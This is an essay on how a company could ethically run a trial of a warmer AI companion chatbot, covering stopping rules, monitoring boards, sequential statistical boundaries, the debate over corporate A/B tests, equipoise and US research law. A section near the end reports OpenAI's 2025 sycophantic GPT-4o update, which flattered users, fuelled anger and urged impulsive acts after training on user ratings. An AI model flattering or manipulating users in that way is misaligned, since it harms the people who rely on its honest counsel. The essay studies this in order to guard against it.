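A weight-management trial in Beijing offers a useful model for deciding when to stop a participant in a chatbot experiment. *Effectiveness and Feasibility of Self-Monitoring for Weight Management* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 204 people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder used a smart scale and a phone app to manage their weight. The protocol lists three criteria for taking a participant off the digital programme: a clinically significant rise in psychiatric symptoms (for example, more than 20% on a standard rating scale), delusions involving the technology, and newly disordered eating.

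For less serious signs, staff do a welfare check on anyone who steps on the scale more than three times a day, or who suddenly stops logging after using the app enthusiastically. If the person is distressed, staff offer counselling and can reduce the number of required weigh-ins.

The company could adapt these criteria as follows. The thresholds in the right-hand column are proposals that nobody has tested.

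| | Weight-management trial | Companion trial |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for general decline | Symptom score rises by more than 20% | Dependence rises by at least one point on a five-point scale, or depression clearly worsens |
| Stop for false beliefs | Delusions involving the technology | A belief about the companion that leads to danger or serious disruption |
| Stop for a harm typical of the treatment | New disordered eating | Several nights of lost sleep in a week, or repeated failed attempts to chat less |
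| Check on the person | More than three weigh-ins a day, or sudden silence after keen use | Twice as much daily use as before the trial, or sudden silence after heavy use |

The companion trial sets its threshold in points because percentages work badly on a short scale. On the five-point dependence scale from the MIT and OpenAI trial, someone who starts at 1 would pass a 20% threshold by moving to 1.25, but someone who starts at 4.5 never could. Nobody who starts above 4 can rise by a full point either, so the company has to rely on the other signs for them. It would also have to add a short depression questionnaire to the weekly ones on loneliness and dependence.

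Scores rise and fall for many reasons, so the company should repeat the questionnaire within a day or two before acting on a rise. Waiting for the next weekly questionnaire would use up a quarter of the trial. If there are signs that a participant is in danger, the company should act without waiting for a second score.

Wu and colleagues plan for their data safety officer to review usage patterns monthly. That may suit a six-month trial, but in a four-week trial the review would come when the participants had finished, so the company would need to check at least weekly.

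Some participants will meet a criterion for stopping but insist that they are happy. If the company asked them on the first day what they would want in this situation, it can start from their answer. It may also overrule them, because it gave them the warmer version only for the study and they will keep their companion in its current form. A participant in the control arm is harder to help. She already has the current version, so the company can offer support and stop the questionnaires, but it has no experimental treatment to withdraw.

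If the company takes participants off the warmer version, it should keep following them, if they agree, and count them in the warmer arm, as with participants who leave by choice. The trial will probably still understate how bad the harm can get, because after a launch nobody would switch users back at the first sign of harm.

### What a monitoring board does

Someone other than the designers of the warmer version has to compare the arms while the trial is running. In clinical trials, this is the job of a monitoring board, often called a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB). According to the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of course slides, a board usually has three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist. It reviews safety, the quality of the data and the results so far, and keeps those results from the research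 team. It then advises the sponsor, who has the final say but almost always agrees.

Wysa, an app that delivers mental health exercises through a chatbot, is a close comparison. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Cheng, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of trials for people aged 45 or over who have chronic pain along with depression or anxiety. Everyone gets the app, and the researchers randomize notifications meant to bring people back to it. The trials' board has three members, all independent of the funder and the researchers, with expertise in mental health, chronic pain, behavioural treatments, statistics and clinical trials. They met before the first participant enrolled and will meet again before each new trial. The invented company's board could likewise meet before each wave.

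The Wysa board's rules for stopping would suit the company less well. Cheng and colleagues plan no interim analysis of the trial's outcomes. They will consider stopping early only if the board decides that the treatment is contributing to serious adverse events and that the risks of continuing outweigh the benefits. They argue that the risk is low and that everyone gets the same established therapy. Serious events include death, hospital stays, new psychosis and new substance dependence, but worsening depression or anxiety counts as non-serious. Under these rules, hundreds of companion users could become dependent on the app and the board would have no reason to stop the trial.

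Some boards have no stopping rule. Levin, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *A randomized controlled trial of customized adherence enhancement (CAE-E)*, planned a trial to help 190 people with bipolar disorder take their medication. They appointed a three-person board but specified "no interim analyses or stopping guidelines", because they judged the trial minimal risk. Individual participants could still be removed from the trial if their condition got worse. Having no stopping rule is reasonable when the treatment is a few sessions with a social worker about taking medication, but it would be a poor precedent for a trial that may well exceed minimal risk.

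An experiment consisting of a single 15-minute chat doesn't need a board, because it ends before a board could meet and a researcher who watches for distress protects participants better. A board is worth having when a harm can be detected only by comparing the arms, when more people are still waiting to enrol, and when the researchers have a stake in the result. The invented trial meets all three conditions. Its board should include a clinician who treats addiction or loneliness, and perhaps someone who has used a companion chatbot for years and can tell an ordinary bad week from a worrying one.

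The company would also have to hide interim results from its own staff. Product teams are used to following A/B tests on a dashboard, but *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) advises that only the board and one designated statistician should see them. A designer who knows that the warmer version is doing badly might adjust it halfway through, and one who knows that it is doing well might press for an early launch.

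### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. They often express the difference as a z-score:

z = difference between the arms / standard error

The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. In a single analysis, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

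The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to one look at the data. A board that looks after each of four equally spaced waves, and stops whenever z passes 1.96, has a 12.6% risk of at least one false alarm, according to the University of Washington slides. This is lower than the 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴) that four independent looks would give, because each look includes the data from the previous ones. For ten looks the risk is 19.3%, and a board that kept looking forever would be certain to find a "significant" difference eventually.

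Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial of two identical treatments to illustrate the risk of stopping early. When each arm had 143 people, 45 had succeeded in one and 29 in the other, a significant difference (p = 0.042). By the end of the trial the gap was still 16 people, but the arms were so much larger that it was no longer significant (p = 0.212). If the researchers had stopped at the early look, they would have reported an effect that didn't exist.

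Repeated checks also raise the false-alarm rate in product tests. In the simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, stopping at any significant difference raised the rate above 8% with two looks at the data and above 11% with four. Spotify's *sequential testing* describes an experiment platform that can analyse a test every day and corrects for this with adjusted thresholds, so the invented company can't claim that the method is too unusual for industry.

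### Three kinds of boundary

A trial can keep its overall risk of a false alarm at about 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Statisticians call these stricter thresholds boundaries. The three best-known differ in how they divide the risk between early and late looks.

Stuart Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. With four looks, z has to pass 2.36 at each one. This makes it fairly easy to stop early, but the last look is stricter than it would be in a trial without interim looks. For example, a final z-score of 2.2 is not significant, although it would have been if nobody had looked earlier. According to the University of Washington slides, Pocock himself recommends against the procedure.

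The O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts very high and falls with each look. At the kth look, it equals the first threshold divided by the square root of k. With four looks, the thresholds are 4.05, 2.86 (4.05/√2), 2.34 and 2.02. Only a very large difference can stop the trial at the first look, but the threshold at the last look is only slightly stricter than in an ordinary analysis.

The Haybittle-Peto boundary is the simplest stopping boundary. In its original form, a trial stops early if z passes 3 at any interim look, and otherwise its final result counts as conclusive if z passes 1.96. The boundary works however the looks are spaced, but it keeps the overall false-alarm rate only approximately at 5%. Because the threshold drops suddenly at the end, a trial could continue after z reached 2.9 at the third look, then count as conclusive with a z of 2.0 at the fourth and final look, even though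 the evidence had weakened.

Each cell in the table shows the z-score threshold, followed by the number of people in the warmer arm of the invented trial who would have to deteriorate to cross it. A person deteriorates if they meet one of the individual stopping criteria. The counts are based on 5% of people in the current arm deteriorating.

| Look | People per arm | Deteriorated, current arm | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
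|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After wave 1 | 500 | 25 | 2.36 (44) | 4.05 (61) | 3 (50) |
| After wave 2 | 1,000 | 50 | 2.36 (76) | 2.86 (82) | 3 (84) |
| After wave 3 | 1,500 | 75 | 2.36 (106) | 2.34 (106) | 3 (116) |
| After wave 4 | 2,000 | 100 | 2.36 (136) | 2.02 (130) | 1.96 (129) |

Under O'Brien-Fleming, the first wave could produce 60 deteriorations in the warmer arm and 25 in the current one without reaching the boundary.

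SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics program, compares two designs with four looks at the data and a 90% chance of detecting a given effect. If the effect is real, the Pocock design has a 27% chance of stopping at the first look and a 58% chance of stopping by the second, compared with less than 1% and 29% for O'Brien-Fleming. But a Pocock trial that runs to the end needs 18% more participants than a trial without interim looks, while an O'Brien-Fleming trial needs only 2% more.

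### The invented trial at the halfway point

Suppose that after two waves, 5.0% of the 1,000 people in the current arm and 7.8% of the 1,000 in the warmer arm have deteriorated. The rate across both arms is 6.4%.

z = (0.078 − 0.050) / √(0.064 × 0.936 × 2/1,000) = 0.028 / 0.0109 ≈ 2.56

This crosses Pocock's boundary (2.36) but not O'Brien-Fleming's (2.86) or Haybittle-Peto's (3). All three are respectable methods, but given the same 28 extra people, a board using Pocock's would stop the warmer arm and a board using either of the others would start the third wave.

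If the rates stayed the same, z would reach about 3.1 after the third wave and cross all three boundaries. The stricter methods would therefore require one more wave, in which another 500 people would get the warmer version and about 14 more of them would deteriorate than if they had used the current one. But these methods would also make the company less likely to abandon a harmless product halfway through because of a fluke. The company can't use statistics alone to decide how many more people becoming dependent would be acceptable for a more reliable answer.

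The company therefore has to choose its stopping rule before the first wave. If it waited until z was 2.56, it could choose O'Brien-Fleming in order to continue the trial, and cite a textbook to justify the choice. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomized trials, calls for researchers to specify their method for repeated looks at the data in the protocol.

Crossing a boundary need not trigger a stop automatically. Ciolino and colleagues regard boundaries as guidelines, which a board should consider with everything else it knows. This board would want to know how serious the 78 cases were, whether both waves showed the same pattern, and whether users in the second wave were lonelier when they joined. It could also recommend a pause, which would be easy because the company can delay the third wave while staff contact the people who deteriorated.

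Discretion is risky, though, because a company with a launch date will tend to find something reassuring in the details. If the trial crosses the boundary the company chose in advance, the board should recommend stopping unless it finds a specific error, such as a faulty questionnaire in one arm.

In a trial with only two arms, stopping the warmer arm also ends the comparison. A trial with several levels of warmth, like the UK one, could drop the most harmful level and continue with the rest.

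A board also has to notice when both arms do badly. If 78 people had deteriorated in each arm, z would be zero and the result would not cross any stopping boundary, even though 156 of 2,000 participants had deteriorated. The cause might be the time of year, the questionnaires or the app itself. The board could recommend stopping the whole trial, but the users would still have the app.

### Should evidence of harm face a lower bar?

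Statisticians developed these boundaries mainly for trials that might stop because a treatment works. A strict early threshold makes sense in those trials because doctors who adopt a useless drug after early results that looked good by chance may prescribe it for years. But sometimes waiting for stronger evidence would do unacceptable harm. The University of Washington slides describe a trial of the HIV drug AZT in which 13 babies whose mothers received the drug had caught the virus, compared with 40 in the placebo group. The z-score was 4.03, and every further month on placebo would have meant more infected babies.

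Nobody suffers comparably from waiting a few months for a warmer chatbot, so the company doesn't need a rule for stopping the trial early because users like the new version or spend more time with it.

If the board stops the warmer arm because of a false alarm, users miss a version they might have enjoyed and the company loses some revenue, but if it misses a real harm, more people become dependent on the chatbot. Ciolino and colleagues point out that side effects become less acceptable as the likely benefit shrinks, and that an event that is unsurprising among heart patients would be alarming in a behavioural trial with healthy people. In the UK trial, a month of using a warm chatbot brought no measurable benefit to mental health, so there is little benefit to weigh against the harm.

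This is a reason to set a lower threshold. Pocock's 2.36 divides the 5% risk equally between the two directions, so a harmless warmer version has a 2.5% chance of being stopped for harm. If the company accepts a 5% chance in that direction, the University of Washington table gives a threshold of 2.07 for four looks. After two waves, 73 deteriorations in the warmer arm would then be enough to stop, compared with 76 under the ordinary Pocock boundary and 82 under O'Brien-Fleming.

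If the board applied the lower bar for harm separately to dependence, loneliness, sleep, depression and cancelled plans, at least one of them would quite likely cross it by chance. The company should choose one main measure of harm for the stopping boundary and leave the others to the board's judgement. A false alarm can also do harm, because the finding that warm chatbots cause dependence would spread, and other companies might drop a style that is better for some users.

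The current version could also be the worse one, because attachment in the UK trial peaked at moderate warmth. Some psychiatric trials monitor both groups for harm. *To continue or not to continue* describes a trial that compares staying on antipsychotic medication after a first episode of psychosis with reducing or stopping it. An independent statistician checks after one year and after three years whether either group is doing markedly worse, using O'Brien-Fleming thresholds.

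The company should watch both arms too, but it has a reason to treat them differently. Stopping because the warmer arm does worse only returns people to the companion they had before, whereas acting on worse results in the current arm means changing the companions of two million people, many of whom are attached to them as they are. The company could therefore use a Pocock-type threshold of 2.07 for harm from the warmer version and the O'Brien-Fleming thresholds for harm from the current one.

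### Harms that interim looks can miss

Boundaries work for harms that affect several people in a hundred. For very rare ones, a board may see nothing at all, and zero events can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the trial runs to the end and none of the 2,000 people in the warmer arm dies by suicide. If the true risk per person is p, the chance of seeing no deaths among n people is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

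If n people each have a risk p of an event, the chance of seeing no events falls to 5% when np is about 3. Any risk up to 3/n is therefore reasonably compatible with seeing none. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,000 people, the limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

Even a much smaller risk could cause many deaths. If the warmer version caused one suicide for every 10,000 users, there would be an 82% chance that it caused none among 2,000 participants, but 200 people would die if all two million users received it. To rule out a risk of that size, the company would need 30,000 participants without a single death. The board therefore can't wait for statistical evidence. It should examine every serious event individually, pause enrolment if the companion may have contributed, and watch for more common warning signs, such as users telling the companion that they want to die.

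Dependence may also appear late, as most of the rise in separation distress did in the UK trial. Some harm may become visible only after people lose the warmer version. Drug researchers have reason to keep monitoring participants after stopping a treatment. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of atabecestat, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. Its researchers ended the trial after enrolling 557 of a planned 1,650 people because of signs of serious liver trouble. They stopped the drug at once but followed participants for another six months.

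The company can use late results if it leaves a week between waves, which the board needs to meet anyway. The first wave's two-month follow-up would then arrive during the third wave, so the board would know whether the first 500 people had recovered before it let the last 500 start.

### How stopping early distorts the result

A trial that stops early because of a large difference tends to exaggerate it, since a smaller difference wouldn't have stopped the trial. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, shows this with simulated trials that allowed up to ten looks at the data and used Pocock's boundary. The true effect was 0.35 standard deviations, but the average estimate among trials with a significant result was 0.53.

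In the invented trial, the observed difference is 2.8 percentage points, or one extra deterioration for every 36 people. With 50 cases in the current arm, the trial could have stopped after the second wave under Pocock's boundary only if the observed difference was at least 2.6 points. If the true difference is 1.5 points, a trial that stopped there must have overestimated it. The company should therefore report that it stopped the trial early and shouldn't treat "one in 36" as a precise figure.

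The uncertainty is large even without this bias. The ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 4.9 points, which among two million users would mean 14,000 to 98,000 extra people deteriorating. If the company ran all four waves and the rates stayed the same, the interval would narrow to between 1.3 and 4.3 points, but about 28 more people would deteriorate in the process.

If the company is only deciding whether to launch this version, the extra precision hardly justifies giving it to more people, since the whole interval already lies on the side of harm. Precision would matter more if the company wanted to know how much warmth is safe, but then it would do better to test a milder version in a new trial.

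### When the outcome is the harm

The invented trial measures dependence, so by the time it clearly showed that warmth causes dependence, it would already have harmed people. Ciolino and colleagues note that researchers can apply the usual stopping boundaries when a trial's main outcome is itself a safety outcome. Those boundaries solve the statistical problem, but the company must still decide how much dependence it is prepared to cause in order to measure it.

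A trial can limit the harm to participants by measuring dependence early. A one-point rise that staff notice in the second week, and that may fade after a return to the current version, is a much milder harm than being unable to stop for months. But nobody knows how often an early rise leads to lasting trouble. Some participants who reach the threshold would have been fine, and the board may stop a trial over a change that would have passed. Stopping too early is still better than stopping too late when nobody needs the product.

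If the warmer version reduced loneliness a good deal and increased dependence a little, the board might reasonably let the trial continue. But the company should write down before the first wave how large a fall in loneliness would justify a given rise in dependence. Otherwise it can later describe any increase in attachment as proof that people value their companions.

The board shouldn't count time spent in the app as a benefit when it weighs benefits against harms. In the Wysa trials, Cheng and colleagues treat a return to the app as a success, because the app delivers therapy exercises and people who never open it can't benefit from them. Someone who opens a companion app more often may be enjoying it more or finding it harder to stay away, and the board can't tell which from the usage log.

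## Is testing a change on some users worse than releasing it to all?

The company could avoid consent forms, monitoring boards and stopping rules by skipping the trial and releasing the warmer version to all two million users, most of whom would think of it as an update. It seems odd to require these safeguards for a trial on 4,000 volunteers but not for a change to everyone's companion.

Michelle Meyer, the bioethicist who defended the Facebook experiment, thinks people often make the mistake of being more suspicious when a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions than when it gives everyone one of them untested. Meyer coined the term "A/B illusion" for this mistake in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015).

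### Meyer's argument

Meyer's *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015) explains the idea with an example about retirement savings. A chief executive suspects that employees would save more if their yearly letter told them what colleagues of the same age were saving. She could add this to everyone's letter, but if savings then rose, she wouldn't know whether the letter was the cause. To find out, she would have to send the new letter to a random half of the staff, and telling them about the test in advance would change how they behaved. The argument for letting her do this has four premises:

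1. She may send everyone the old letter without asking them.
2. She may also send everyone the new letter without asking them.
3. If chance decides who gets which letter, nobody receives anything worse than she could have sent them anyway, and nobody has less say in the matter.
4. The comparison shows which letter works better, and sending everyone the same letter doesn't.

The comparison is therefore no worse than sending everyone either letter, and usually better because she learns something.

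Meyer limits the argument to low-risk tests of how a company's practices affect the people subject to them, when asking for consent would spoil the results. Meyer thinks the company should ask if doing so is merely inconvenient, and also favours independent review beforehand and debriefing afterwards. These limits partly answer the law professor Ryan Calo, who objected that firms sometimes experiment to learn how to extract more money from customers.

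The hypothetical company can't use this argument to justify skipping consent, since it can ask its users and still get a fair comparison. But the argument is still relevant to whether the trial needs a stronger justification than releasing the change to everyone untested.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, looked for the A/B illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director would print the precautions on every doctor's badge, some that the director would hang posters, and some that the director would randomly assign patients to one method or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate),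 participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

In four of the studies, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had informed the patients or asked for their consent. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a uniform policy made this complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either. Healthcare workers disliked the experiments about as much as the public did.

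Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical condition*. Across six studies, participants accepted an experiment when they accepted every policy in it, even if the experiment involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. If they found one of the policies unacceptable, they objected to the experiment too, but less than to the policy itself. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer that wants its staff to go to the gym. People don't mind the employer testing a payment for going, but they do mind it testing a fine for staying away. Simonsohn thinks they dislike the fine itself.

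Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, also found a statistical problem in Meyer and colleagues' earlier work, which they illustrate with desserts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert or a peanut dessert is a problem for 30% of people, but an experiment that serves both is a problem for 60%, even though nobody in the example dislikes experiments. Each of Meyer and colleagues' participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated people's least-liked policy by pairing answers from different participants. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiments had an average rating of 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

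In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then asked 1,955 people to rate the two policies and the experiment comparing them, so the researchers no longer had to guess which policy each person liked less.

| Scenario | Least-liked policy (1 to 5) | Experiment (1 to 5) | Ranked experiment worst | Ranked experiment best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
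| Hospital safety reminders | 3.63 | 3.33 | 46% | 37% |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 37% | 59% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 55% | 23% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 49% | 34% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 31% | 42% |

In four of the five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they themselves liked least. The dessert problem can't explain this. But most people ranked the drug experiment best of the three options, and it had the lowest average rating because a minority objected strongly.

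Later replications have not settled the dispute. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports one exact repetition and six variations, with 5,200 participants in all. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, only the exact repetition found the aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the variations changed too much at once. For example, participants had to judge several hospitals on six measures each and may have stopped paying attention. Vogt, Heck and colleagues found in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* that between 28% and 57% of people rated an experiment below their least-liked option, depending on the scenario and on whether they were clinicians or laypeople. Between 6% and 35% rated it above their favourite.

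People may also choose an experiment that they hesitate to approve of. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about ways to inform low-income households about a scheme for replacing old refrigerators. Only 39% called an experiment the morally best option, but 61% of those asked for their preference said they would choose it. In another group, whose choice could determine what happened to 200 households, 72% chose the experiment. However, these participants were deciding for other people and might have felt differently about being in the experiment themselves. Some could also earn money by using the results to make predictions.

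Some people clearly object to harmless experiments, but how many depends on the setting and the wording. The company can learn little from this about its own trial, because Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose policies that people found acceptable. The finding that people judge an experiment largely by its worst arm is more useful. If the company surveys users beforehand, it should ask whether they would accept the warmer version for everyone.

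### Where the argument breaks down for companions

Nobody doubts that an employer may tell staff what their colleagues save, but it is much less clear that a company may give everyone a companion it suspects of making people dependent. If the trial would produce 87 extra cases of the dependency pattern, as estimated earlier, a full release would produce about 87,000, because about a thousand times as many people would get the warmer version. The estimate of 87 is rough, but the ratio would be the same if the true number were higher or lower.

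If the company is going to launch the warmer version anyway, this is a strong reason to test it first. But the company could leave its companion as it is. A manager can't excuse harming 87 people on the grounds that the company could have harmed 87,000. Meyer accepts that some practices should be stopped rather than tested, such as a social network's attempt to swing an election. Meyer also thinks that some risky innovations should be tested in small trials before release, as new drugs are. A warmer companion seems to be one of these innovations, so releasing it untested would be worse than running the trial, but the trial would still need safeguards.

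The premise that nobody receives anything worse is also partly false. Participants in the warmer arm have to get used to two changes, because their companion changes back at the end of the test, whereas a full release would involve only one. An employee probably won't care whether next year's letter resembles this year's, but someone who has confided in the same companion for two years may care more about it staying the same than about how warm it is.

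A release changes every user's companion, but openly, so users can compare notes. In a secret test, a user whose companion starts behaving strangely may ask about it on a forum and hear that everyone else's is fine. Consent removes most of this disadvantage because participants know that a change may come and when it will end.

Looking for a harm isn't the same as wanting it. Some people may also feel that the trial is worse because the experimenter sets out to measure dependence, whereas a release might cause it as a side effect. But one test of whether the experimenter wants the harm is whether the trial would fail if nobody became dependent. The company's trial would succeed, because the company would have learned that the warmer version is probably safe. By contrast, a study that made people dependent in order to test treatments for dependence would fail without the harm, so its researchers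 would be using participants' harm as a means. A release can have the same fault if the company expects to earn more because users will find it harder to stay away.

### Is the company really uncertain?

Doctors who randomize patients face a similar problem, because they could be giving half of them the worse treatment. The usual justification is equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which treatment is better for the participants. Usually, experts as a group must be uncertain, so a doctor with a hunch can still take part. Meyer and colleagues note that many ethicists would reject a trial that assigned people to a treatment known to be worse than the standard care available outside the trial.

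Equipoise is uncertainty about which version is better for participants. If a company expects the warmer version to raise both engagement and dependence, it can't claim equipoise by treating the engagement as an offsetting benefit, because extra engagement is mainly good for the company. If it is confident that dependence will rise and has no reason to expect a benefit to users, it isn't in equipoise, because it expects people given the warmer version to do worse.

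The existing evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, since attachment in the UK trial peaked at moderate warmth. The average volunteer did not benefit, but the trial didn't settle whether some lonely users would. Independent experts could therefore reasonably be uncertain about which version is better. A company that predicts more dependence in its own launch plan would find it harder to claim uncertainty, so reviewers should ask to see its forecasts.

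Equipoise always concerns a particular comparison. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the two groups that had conversations and did not fall in the others. This result gives no reason to expect that the company's warmer companion would help its users more than the one they already have, though the company might cite it as a sign that the warmer one could help lonely people.

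A trial without equipoise isn't always wrong. Healthy volunteers take new drugs in early trials without expecting any medical benefit, and ethics boards allow this if the risk is small, the volunteers understand it and the knowledge is worth having. But without equipoise, the company could no longer say the trial exposes nobody to anything worse. If it suspects its current version is already too warm, it could test a more reserved one instead.

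Consent can still be necessary when experts don't know which option is better. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a trial that compared removing the whole breast with removing only the tumour. Even if doctors didn't know which operation worked better, many women had good reasons to prefer one. Similarly, a user who lives alone might accept some risk of dependence for more comfort, while a user who is trying to cut down on chatbot use would refuse.

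### What OpenAI's tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o on a small number of ChatGPT users and then released it to everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

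OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. The A/B tests then used similar ratings, along with data on which of two answers people preferred and how they used the model. These measures show whether people like a model and keep using it, and people often like being agreed with. The tests were therefore likely to favour a flattering model for the same reason that training had produced one.

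OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process either. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and launched the model because users in the A/B test liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

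This case challenges the premise that a comparison yields knowledge. OpenAI learned only about the outcomes it had measured in its A/B test, and the result gave it a reason to overrule testers who had noticed something wrong. Without the test, OpenAI might have given their doubts more weight.

Short tests are particularly likely to mislead a company about the effects of warmth. OpenAI said in its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the UK trial, the appeal of the warm chatbots faded over the month while attachment grew, so a test lasting a few days would have measured the appeal at its peak and missed most of the attachment.

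OpenAI's account gives no figures for how many people the update harmed or how badly. The wider evidence on flattery is also hard to interpret. Tappin discusses a study in *Science* in which people talked to an AI about a real quarrel. Those who talked to a flattering AI were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise than those who talked to an unflattering one. But in one of the experiments, the researchers told the unflattering AI to regard the user's behaviour as unacceptable. A sympathetic friend might also have taken the user's side, so the study doesn't show that flattering chatbots leave people worse off than their usual ways of dealing with a quarrel.

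After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing of some updates. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it has since concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It is giving more weight to hands-on testing of a model's behaviour and consistency, partly because so many people now depend on its models in their daily lives.

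### The harm of testing too little

A company that releases an untested change to everyone is also taking a risk with its users, and it has a harder time learning what the change did. If the company released the warmer version to all two million users in October and they were lonelier by January, it couldn't tell whether the new version or the winter had caused this, because nobody would still be using the old version for comparison.

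Intuition is a poor substitute for a trial. Meyer and colleagues cite a test in which Pearson Education added encouraging messages to its teaching software for some students but not others. Critics condemned the company for experimenting on students, but the students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had trusted its instincts, it might well have given everyone the worse version.

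Meyer argues that a company with conflicting evidence about whether its product hurts people has a responsibility to try to find out. Companies can't run a trial of every change, but digital products are unusually quick and cheap to test, which strengthens the duty. Assigning users to different versions of a companion chatbot is cheap, but testing for dependence is slower because it takes weeks to appear. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and a four-week trial before each would have taken about 20 weeks in total. That delay would matter, but it would be modest for a product that 500 million people were using every week.

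Chatbot companies already run many A/B tests. If these tests measure only how much users like and use a chatbot, running more of them could make products more harmful, as the example of manipulative farewells suggests. Users need more trials that measure dependence, loneliness and sleep, and that last long enough to detect changes in them.

Such trials help users only if the company acts on the results. Meyer holds that a company that tests a practice and keeps it despite important findings must sometimes publish them, especially if it tested people without their consent and at some added risk. The hypothetical company does ask for consent, but it still exposes 2,000 people to a suspected harm. It can justify that only if the results could change its plans. If it intends to launch the warmer version regardless, it should at least tell the other users what the trial found before they get that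 version.

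## Who reviews a company's experiments on its own users?

Most of the safeguards discussed so far depend on someone insisting on them, which in research is usually an ethics board's job. But the law rarely requires an American company to consult an ethics board when it pays for its own experiment. In most states, the invented company could give 2,000 people the warmer companion with only a product manager's approval, without breaking any research law.

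### Whom the Common Rule binds

The Common Rule, as published in the eCFR, covers research on people that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, including research by private companies. The invented company would need an ethics board's approval if it ran its trial on a federal grant, but not if it paid for the same trial itself. The number of participants and the risk to them don't change this.

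Defenders of A/B tests also often argue that product tests don't need review because they don't aim at generalizable knowledge and so aren't research. Companies seldom need this argument, because the source of funding usually determines whether review is required.

Many universities hold all their research to similar standards, whoever pays for it. They could once promise this to the government by "checking the box" on a form called the Federalwide Assurance, which allowed OHRP, the office that enforces the Common Rule for HHS, to investigate their privately funded studies too. OHRP removed the box when it revised the form in March 2026, as the research-ethics training provider CITI Program explains. Universities can keep the policy as an internal rule, an option NCURA Magazine (2024) had already described, but OHRP no longer oversees it. If a university's board wrongly approved a company-funded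 companion trial, participants couldn't expect OHRP to step in.

### Maryland's broader law

Since 2002, Maryland has required "all research using a human subject" to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds it (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, 2025). In a letter to the governor, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) explained that the law keeps the federal exemptions, but that researchers shouldn't decide for themselves that their own study is exempt. The exemption for benign interventions wouldn't help the invented company anyway, because the trial lasts four weeks. The law also lets anyone ask to see an ethics board's minutes, with confidential parts removed.

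It isn't clear whether Maryland's research law covers A/B tests. In 2014, James Grimmelmann complained to the state that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had broken the law. Facebook replied that the law didn't apply to it. Techdirt agreed, arguing that companies test products to improve them and that, on Grimmelmann's reading, even a taste test of Coke and Pepsi would need an ethics board. Doug Gansler, then the attorney general, promised to review the complaint, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, but that didn't settle what the law means. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful research, but not if a federal agency has decided that an investigation isn't warranted, according to the 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health*.

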